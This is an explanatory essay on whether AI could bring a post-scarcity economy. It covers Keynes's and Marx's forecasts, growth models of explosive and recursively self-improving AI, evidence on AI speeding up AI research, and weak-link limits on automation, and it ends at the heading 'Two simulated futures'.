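# Could AI Bring a Post-Scarcity Economy, and Who Would Hold Power in It?

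## What would count as a post-scarcity economy?

In a post-scarcity economy, machines make most goods in abundance with very little human labour, and everyone can have those goods cheaply or free, though some things stay scarce. The idea is older than the computer, and philosophers, economists, anarchists and novelists have written versions of it. Recent progress in AI and robotics has led technology executives to talk about it regularly. They expect software to take over the mental part of production and robots the physical part.

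Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has the version of a post-scarcity economy that currently draws the most attention. He told reporters at the White House on September 29, 2026 that by far the most likely result of advanced AI was an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. He contrasted this with universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Kanchwala notes that Musk did not explain how the two differ when he used the phrase "universal high income" at a British summit in 2023. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, interprets the difference as one of scale: a basic income sets a floor, whereas Musk expects machines to raise output so much that everyone could live well above it.

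Musk went further in an interview released a few days earlier, where he doubted that money would matter at all and predicted more goods and services than people could consume. He said that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, adds that Musk has repeatedly pushed back his timelines and that his Tesla pay package includes a target of one million humanoid robots. Both facts bear on how much weight to give his predictions.

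Musk's remarks forecast that production will rise enormously and that everyone will share in the results. According to Hilotin, the rise in production would require much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a vast expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing capacity, all at the same time. Hilotin also observes that nobody has yet demonstrated a mechanism for sharing the results with everyone on such a scale. The remarks also do not quite fit together, because they predict both high incomes and a world where money has stopped mattering, yet an income is useful only where goods have prices.

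### Three meanings of post-scarcity

People who use the term may have any of these conditions in mind:

- Basic needs: society can give everyone food, housing, heating, medicine and schooling at trivial cost, and does so.
- Nearly free goods: most of what people buy, luxuries included, costs next to nothing.
- No unmet wants: nobody lacks anything they would like to have.

Economists could test the basic-needs claim with ordinary methods. They would choose a basket of essentials, calculate what share of national output it would take to supply the whole population, and count the people who still go without. The contents of the basket are open to dispute. Economists could also test the claim about nearly free goods, one good at a time, once someone has defined how cheap "nearly free" is and how many goods make "most". But an economy could meet that condition without meeting everyone's basic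 needs. Clothes, films and telephones could become almost free in a country where rent still took half of a worker's pay. A useful definition of post-scarcity therefore has to include the essentials among the cheap goods and require that people can actually get them.

No such test exists for the claim that no want would go unmet, because wants have no fixed list. Someone who owns a castle can want a bigger one, or one on a better hill. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, whose satisfaction lifts people above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. Machines cannot meet them for everyone, because not everyone can be above their neighbours. Keynes therefore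 limited his prediction to absolute needs, and later writers on post-scarcity commonly say that some goods will stay scarce. Musk's castle comes closest to the claim that every want would be met, but serious writers defend the versions about basic needs and nearly free goods.

### The economic terms

Economists call a thing scarce if using it for one purpose means giving up another, even if there is no shortage. A baker with one oven, for example, must choose between baking bread and cakes at any one time. Tap water is scarce in this sense even in a rainy country, but at a fraction of a penny per litre, households hardly ever have to think about using it. In a post-scarcity economy, people would treat most goods this way, though they would still have to make choices.

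Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, leaving out fixed costs already paid. In the same bakery, one more loaf takes some flour, a little gas and a few minutes' work, but no new oven. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. A mixer that lets the baker make forty loaves an hour instead of twenty doubles productivity. The labour share and the capital share are the fractions of income that go to workers as wages and to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. If the bakery has £100 left after paying for flour and gas, and pays £60 of that in wages, its labour share is 60 percent and its capital share 40 percent. Economists calculate the same fractions for whole countries.

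Scarcity rent is income from owning something whose supply nobody can easily increase. A landlord can charge a baker more for the only shop beside a railway station than for an identical shop a mile away, without doing any extra work. A low marginal cost does not guarantee a low price, because the price can also include scarcity rent and firms have to recover their fixed costs.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. A mixer replaces kneading by hand quite well, but extra ovens cannot replace flour. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is above one, firms can largely work around a shortage of either input. If it is below one, a shortage of either limits total output. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether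 the elasticity between human and machine work is above or below one.

### Marx and the free time of the few

Karl Marx wrote an early version of the argument in 1857 and 1858, in notes now known as the "Fragment on Machines", which MR Online (2019) hosts in English translation. Marx reasoned that as industry applies more science, output depends less on how many hours people work and more on the power of the machines they use. The worker then stands beside the production process as its "watchman and regulator". Society could cut necessary labour to a minimum and leave everyone time for art and science. Marx quoted with approval an 1821 pamphlet that called a nation truly wealthy when its working day was six hours rather than twelve.

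He did not think machines would bring this about on their own. Their owners profit from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond what their own upkeep requires, so they have a reason to turn every hour saved into more work. Only a few people have free time under this arrangement, and free time would grow for everyone only once the workers themselves took possession of the surplus.

The passage is more famous than its place in Marx's work would suggest. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the text, argues that it departs from the main line of his thought and focuses too narrowly on fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment). It is safer to read the passage as a sketch than as Marx's settled theory. Still, it distinguishes the power to produce from the power to claim what is produced.

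### Keynes's forecast and what came of it

Keynes expected economic growth to end scarcity without a revolution. Writing during a slump, he described the "technological unemployment" of the time as a temporary maladjustment, which arose because industry was learning to economise on labour faster than it could find new uses for it. He predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Barring important wars and an important increase in population, he thought the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved by then or within sight of solution. People would still work a little, mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do, and a fifteen-hour week would share out the remaining work.

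Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared the forecast with British data. Fifteen hours a week comes to 780 hours a year.

| Year | Men's working hours per year | Real GDP per person (1931 = 100) | Real consumption per person (1931 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |
| 1951 | 2,333 | 143 | 119 |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 247 | 187 |
| 1991 | 2,044 | 377 | 317 |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 515 | 468 |
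| Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 780 | 400 to 800 | |

Income per person was already within the predicted range with almost two decades left, but hours had fallen by only about a quarter, while Keynes had expected a fall of more than two thirds. Newer figures are also far above the 780 hours a year his prediction implies. JILPT's *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a Japanese handbook of labour statistics, gives OECD data for men and women, including part-timers. Between 1985 and 2024, average annual hours per worker fell from 1,882 to 1,796 in the United States, from 1,613 to 1,512 in the United Kingdom and from 1,666 to 1,331 in Germany. The OECD compiles these series to follow each country over time, so they are a poor guide to differences between countries.

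The income half of the forecast required less growth than it seems to. A fourfold rise over a century needs growth of 1.4 percent a year, and an eightfold rise needs 2.1 percent. Keynes had only to assume that compound growth would continue, though that was a bold assumption in the depression of 1930. British income per person did grow by about 2 percent a year between 1931 and 2011, even though his forecast was conditional on there being no major war and no large rise in population, and both occurred. The economist Benjamin Friedman, in an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, called him "remarkably prescient" about productivity.

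Keynes's prediction about working hours also depended on how people would respond to higher wages. Someone whose pay rises from £10 to £50 an hour can better afford a free afternoon, which economists call the income effect. But taking four hours off now costs that person £200 in lost pay instead of £40, which they call the substitution effect. Keynes in effect assumed that the income effect would be much stronger. Crafts collects other economists' explanations for why hours fell less than Keynes predicted, including new products that created new wants, advertising, and the wish to keep up with or outdo other people. That wish belongs to Keynes's own category of relative needs, which he had expected to matter less to most people as they grew richer. Economists have not settled how much each explanation matters, and Friedman changed his mind between his two papers on Keynes's essay.

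Crafts argues that Keynes's forecast was less wrong than it looks, because people took much of their extra leisure at the end of life. A British man aged 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mostly because he would live longer. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework combined rose by 58 percent, and Crafts estimates that Keynes's forecast, restated for a lifetime, implied a rise of 53 percent. But people work more in middle age to pay for a long retirement.

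Keynes said nothing about lifetimes, so Crafts's restatement depends on guesses about what he would have assumed for life expectancy and retirement. Keynes's prediction also looks less accurate when housework isn't counted as leisure. Men did far more housework as married women moved into paid jobs, and leisure alone rose by about 42 percent, compared with the 57 percent implied by the restatement.

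So a fivefold rise in average income did not free people from the need to earn, which is evidence against the idea that scarcity ends automatically once output reaches some level. It is weaker evidence about an economy run by AI, because British workers kept long hours while employers still wanted their work and paid more and more for it. Under full automation, where machines can do every task needed for production, working time could drop to fifteen hours a week or to none because nobody would pay for it. Workers might then lose their wages and have no choice about working less, whereas Keynes's readers would have chosen their leisure.

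### Producing enough and being able to claim it

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin brought the word "post-scarcity" into radical politics. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), he argued that material scarcity had supplied the historic rationale for private property, class rule, the patriarchal family and the state. He believed that twentieth-century technology had removed that rationale, and that small communities governed by face-to-face assemblies could now replace markets and governments.

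An institution can outlive its rationale. Rich countries have grown much richer since 1971, and they still have property laws and states. Bookchin's definition partly allowed for this. RevoltLib's *Father of Social Ecology and Anarcho-Communalism* explains that by post-scarcity he meant material abundance in a society whose human relationships had changed to match it, not abundance alone. One can reject his anarchism and still accept that machines do not determine how a society is organized.

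"Age of abundance" therefore covers two separate questions. The first is whether an economy can produce enough, which depends on technology, energy, materials and the tasks that machines do badly. The second is who can claim what it produces, which depends on wages, ownership, taxes and political power. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Keynes's forecast, for example, was of an average, which can rise eightfold while some people get nothing.

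At the White House, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had, including himself. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back. Musk replied that jobs had always changed, which is true but doesn't explain how someone without a job would pay for care. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, presents the exchange alongside figures for the current US system. The United States spent $14,775 per person on healthcare in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable rich countries, and some 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any point in 2025.

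## Why do some growth models predict that AI would make output explode?

Growth of about 2 percent a year would raise living standards eightfold over a century, the top of the range Keynes predicted. Some economists think advanced AI could make growth about ten times faster than in recent history, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, which they call explosive growth. At 30 percent, an eightfold rise would take about eight years.

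The difference is so large because growth compounds. Each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes all earlier increases. At an annual growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Output after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 10.8 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 706 |

After 25 years of 30 percent annual growth, a country would produce in half a day what it once produced in a year. No large economy has kept up that rate. China managed close to 10 percent a year for about three decades from 1980, partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

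Extending a curve that already bends upwards is weak evidence that such rates are coming, because very different processes can look alike early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another starts at the same pace but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the unlimited quantity has reached 32 and the limited one 31. After fifteen years they have reached about 32,800 and 970. A mechanism that would produce such growth is better evidence, because people can check whether its conditions hold and use them to predict when the growth should stop.

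In AI forecasting, a trend in one measure has already proved a poor guide to another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so the gap doesn't mean that AI is improving slowly.

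### Machines that make machines

The simplest mechanism for explosive growth requires no new inventions. The explanation starts with why adding machines does not normally make an economy grow for ever.

Suppose an economy has £1,000 billion of capital and produces £400 billion of goods a year. It saves a quarter of its output and spends that £100 billion on new capital. Wear and obsolescence destroy 5 percent of the old capital, or £50 billion, so capital grows by £50 billion, or 5 percent.

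If the number of workers is fixed, output grows by less than that, because the same people have more machines to run. Economists often assume that output rises with roughly the cube root of capital, which fits a capital share of income of about a third. On that assumption, output grows by only 1.6 percent in the first year. Saving grows only as fast as output, while depreciation grows as fast as the capital stock, so depreciation catches up with saving. Growth stops when capital reaches about £2,830 billion and output £566 billion, because all of the economy's saving, £141 billion a year, then goes to replacing what wears out.

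Full automation removes the fixed input. If machines can do every task, including making more machines, then doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles too. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital, so:

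growth rate = (sY − δK) / K = sA − δ

In the example, A is 0.4, so the growth rate is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year. This time the rate never falls. After 25 years output is about £1,350 billion, well over twice the level at which the economy with fixed labour would have stopped growing.

But 5 percent growth is not explosive. For 30 percent growth at the same saving rate, A would have to be 1.4, which means that machinery would have to produce goods worth its own cost in under nine months instead of two and a half years. If A stayed at 0.4, the economy would have to save 87.5 percent of its output to grow that fast. Much of the argument about explosive growth is therefore about how fast a complete system of robots, factories and mines could copy itself. Robots could speed up the process by working day and night, though the time it takes to build a power station would still slow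 it down.

The formula also assumes that machines can do every task. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled economies in which some essential tasks are hard to automate. The supply of land, minerals and energy also does not grow just because there are more machines. Even if Y = AK holds, it does not guarantee anyone a wage. In Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI (AI and robotics able to do all economically valuable work that people do), the labour share shrinks towards zero.

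### Research that speeds up research

Better technology raises A, so an economy whose technology keeps improving would grow faster every year under full automation. The second mechanism concerns how quickly technology improves. Growth economists commonly use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the amount of research, A is the existing stock of ideas and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas if λ is 1, but only 41 percent more if it is 0.5. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas and the remaining ones are harder.

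Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, that rate falls as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that past studies estimated φ to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has needed ever more research.

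AI could change this by letting ideas produce researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on improving it. The number of AI researchers is then the available compute (computing capacity), C, multiplied by A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting R = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

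new ideas per year = c × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

If compute is fixed, everything depends on whether λ + φ is above or below 1.

| λ + φ | Time for each doubling of A | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Longer than the one before | Slows down, though A keeps rising |
| Exactly 1 | The same every time | Steady exponential growth |
| Above 1 | Shorter than the one before | Accelerates and reaches infinity at a finite date |

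The model can reach infinity by a finite date because each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the last one took. If λ + φ is 2, that fraction is one half. When the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is four years. If λ + φ is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, and the total is about 30 years. A small error in measuring the exponents would therefore shift the date by decades, and an error that took λ + φ below 1 would remove the explosion.

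Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he argues that the growth model would stop fitting earlier than its equation implies. In practice, AI improves in rounds. A laboratory designs an AI model, trains it, tests it and uses it to design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, so finite gains per round cannot add up to infinity by then.

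Some rounds are very short, such as rewriting the software tools around an existing model, but Ord expects the gains from those alone to run out quickly. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over research, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off at some ceiling. The height of that ceiling matters more for abundance than whether growth is technically explosive, because a thousandfold rise in output would transform an economy even if growth then stopped.

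His equations also describe the efficiency of software, not its intelligence, let alone the output of farms and factories. Unlimited efficiency might not make a system good at work whose quality can't be checked automatically.

### What the long-run record can support

Some economists believe that a similar feedback loop operated for most of human history, with people in place of AI. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993. According to Ord, Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which implies a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date.

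In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead described two million years of estimated world output as three phases of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as a weak hint that another phase might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. David Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He added random shocks, fitted the curve to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, and got a median date for infinite output of around 2047. He read that date as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

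The main objection is that the early data are too poor to support such curves. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers estimate it from rough guesses about population and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the evidence does not show smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump to a faster growth rate around 1800 fits the more reliable data about as well as a smooth curve does.

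The curves also fit recent history poorly, because world growth has not sped up since the middle of the twentieth century. Kremer's loop suggests a reason, which is that extra output stopped producing extra researchers once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, extra output could again add researchers, this time by buying chips. The historical fits therefore lend some support to the mechanism, but they are not independent evidence that AI will restart it.

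### From a theoretical possibility to simulations

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined these ideas in one framework in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They derived conditions under which automating production and research leads to faster and faster growth, and showed how essential tasks that resist automation could prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues treat the paper as the foundation of the economic literature on AI improving itself.

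Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year and concluded that economics gave no good reason to rule it out this century. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence unwarranted. Both reviews were written before coding agents did much of the work in AI laboratories, so their sense of how soon the question would matter is more dated than their arguments.

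Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, turned the theory into a simulation that anyone can run. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its model links three parts in a loop:

- Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together determine the supply of effective compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the software).
- Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them.
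- Human and digital workers produce output together with other capital, and the economy invests part of that output in more AI.

Each run produces year-by-year paths for output growth, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated and the division of compute between training AI and running it. Users can change assumptions such as how well AI replaces human work, how costly it is to build capital quickly, and whether displaced workers find other tasks or leave the labour force for good. The results depend on these assumptions, so no single growth figure from the model is a forecast.

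*GATE* assumes that a benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise the consumption of one representative household. Its simulated paths therefore show what it might be worth investing if somebody coordinated everything for the common good, whereas real companies compete, borrow and make mistakes. Because the model has only one household, it has no rich or poor, so it cannot show who would receive the extra output even if output grew by 30 percent a year.

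Work published in 2026 concentrates on the research loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues avoid that term in their technical argument because people define it so differently. They ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a closely related threshold and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above one, each improvement in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

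Feedback through the wider economy can help reach the threshold. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. In the version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues take from Davidson and others, the strengths of the loops add up. Three loops with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would each fade alone, but together they total 1.1, which is enough for acceleration.

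The same framework shows how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the process that AI has not improved. Research could also run short of chips for experiments, good data, or human judgement about which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts.

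### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI was not yet significantly accelerating AI research and development from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, in an interview that The News International covered in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the safety report unless the effect grew a lot within weeks or he was using a looser standard.

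Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it had both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They calculated from this that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

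They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Its best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value would be even lower.

The margin depends heavily on uncertain inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that figure alone would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. By contrast, technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a shorter note with the same title as the paper, call the calibration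 very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI also seems to be contributing more to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Code is only one part of research, but Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done.

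The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

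We would expect a faster fall if AI had begun to contribute heavily to research, but it could have other causes. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that account, the faster fall came from OpenAI working through a backlog of human ideas and unused compute. The curve should then flatten in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas a strong research loop would keep it steep.

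Pretraining loss is also only a partial measure of capability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), citing a METR note, reports that in 2026, however, the loss data break from their trend while broader capability indexes do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

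Progress on capability indexes did speed up earlier, but that may have had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, although one of its four measures showed none. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous author's forum thread, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, but at different times, that would explain Anthropic's later speedup without any contribution from AI doing research.

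The evidence so far is consistent with a real and strengthening loop, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. Forecasters disagree about how soon that could change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In May of that year, Jack Clark of Anthropic had put a 60 percent chance on an AI able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. An AI could do that without setting off an explosion, so the two estimates differ less than they appear to.

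Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not automatically make the whole economy's output explode. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. The acceleration needs only the narrow ones. Computers can test a faster algorithm within minutes, whereas a new way to run a hospital may take years to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any acceleration to appear first in software, mathematics and similar fields. Ordinary companies have seen little effect so far. In a survey the paper cites of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

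## How much would the tasks that machines do badly hold growth back?

AI that writes software in seconds cannot by itself rewire a house or calm a confused patient at night. If such tasks are essential and improve slowly, economists call them weak links, because they limit total output however much the other tasks improve. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired him, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, and the quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for it.

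The most detailed attempt to measure how much weak links matter is *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti. They estimated what automation had contributed to American growth since 1950 and used the results to simulate the coming decades. They revised the paper several times during 2026, and some of the numbers changed a good deal.

### Slowly improving people and fast improving machines

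Jones and Tonetti treat output as a combination of many tasks, all of them essential:

Y = Z × (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that people or machines carry out, and Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better product quality. Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is below one, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a plentiful task adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarcest tasks account for most of it. Even if every task but one were unlimited, the remaining one would keep output finite.

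Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches from people to machines, the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that pace, a self-service checkout's productivity relative to a cashier's would double in the twenty years after a shop installed it.

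On these estimates, people have barely improved at individual tasks, leaving aside the help they get from better tools. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today without a computer would probably not be much better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate of 1950.

They then imagined that machines had kept improving at their historical pace but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, actually grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Freezing automation would have removed 87 percent of that growth, and productivity would have risen by about 12 percent over the whole period instead of 140 percent.

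The loss is so large because making already cheap tasks even cheaper hardly lowers the total cost, which is also why AI research could stall. Growth continued because firms kept automating more tasks, raising the automated share from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023.

The 87 percent figure is based on an assumed σ of 0.3. At 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, still most of the growth. A more serious weakness is the estimate of how many tasks firms automated. No official statistics record this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one by each decade. They call this a heroic measurement. If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines' minimum lead over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation had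 driven most growth.

### What would infinite productivity be worth?

As an extreme case in the same model, suppose AI made some tasks infinitely productive and changed nothing else. Let s be the share of total spending that goes on those tasks today. In a competitive market, a group of tasks makes up the same share of the sum inside the brackets as of total spending, so these tasks account for s of the sum and all the others for 1 − s.

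Once the chosen tasks become unlimited, their part of the sum falls to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) turns it back into output:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer, which makes s one third. They also consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of everything with infinite productivity. The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

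| σ | Unlimited software (s = 2 percent) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = one third) | 95 percent unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive AI in every office job would raise GDP by about 19 percent, roughly as much as nine years of ordinary 2 percent growth. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple GDP. At σ = 1, unlimited software alone would make output infinite. Hardly anyone believes that unlimited software would produce unlimited houses, which is a good reason to put σ below one, but it doesn't establish how far below.

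These multiples measure the value of all output together, so GDP could rise only a little even if some goods became abundant. In the software column, everyone has as much software as they could want, yet GDP hardly moves because people would still pay for food and rent.

Jones and Tonetti have two kinds of evidence on σ. Studies they cite estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines, so σ, the elasticity between the tasks themselves, should be lower.

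The other evidence comes from computers. If σ were above one, cheaper computing would lead firms to buy so much more of it that its share of total income would rise. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though chips have become vastly more powerful. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which calculations to run, which limits the gain from doing them almost instantly.

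That evidence supports a σ below one but doesn't settle its value, and Jones and Tonetti have changed the value they use. They used 0.5 in January slides with nearly the same title as their paper, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), and 0.3 in March. A reader of a later version reports a value of 0.2. These changes alone reduce the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 50 percent to 19 percent and then to 11 percent.

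The formula also treats the displaced office workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those jobs would double. At σ = 0.3, total output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Few programmers could quickly become electricians or nurses, so the increase would probably fall between the two figures.

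A similar adjustment can happen inside a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model workers who give more attention to their remaining tasks when a machine takes over one task. Because the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, the extra attention makes them more valuable, so simply counting the tasks AI can do gives a misleading estimate of automation's effect.

### Two simulated futures

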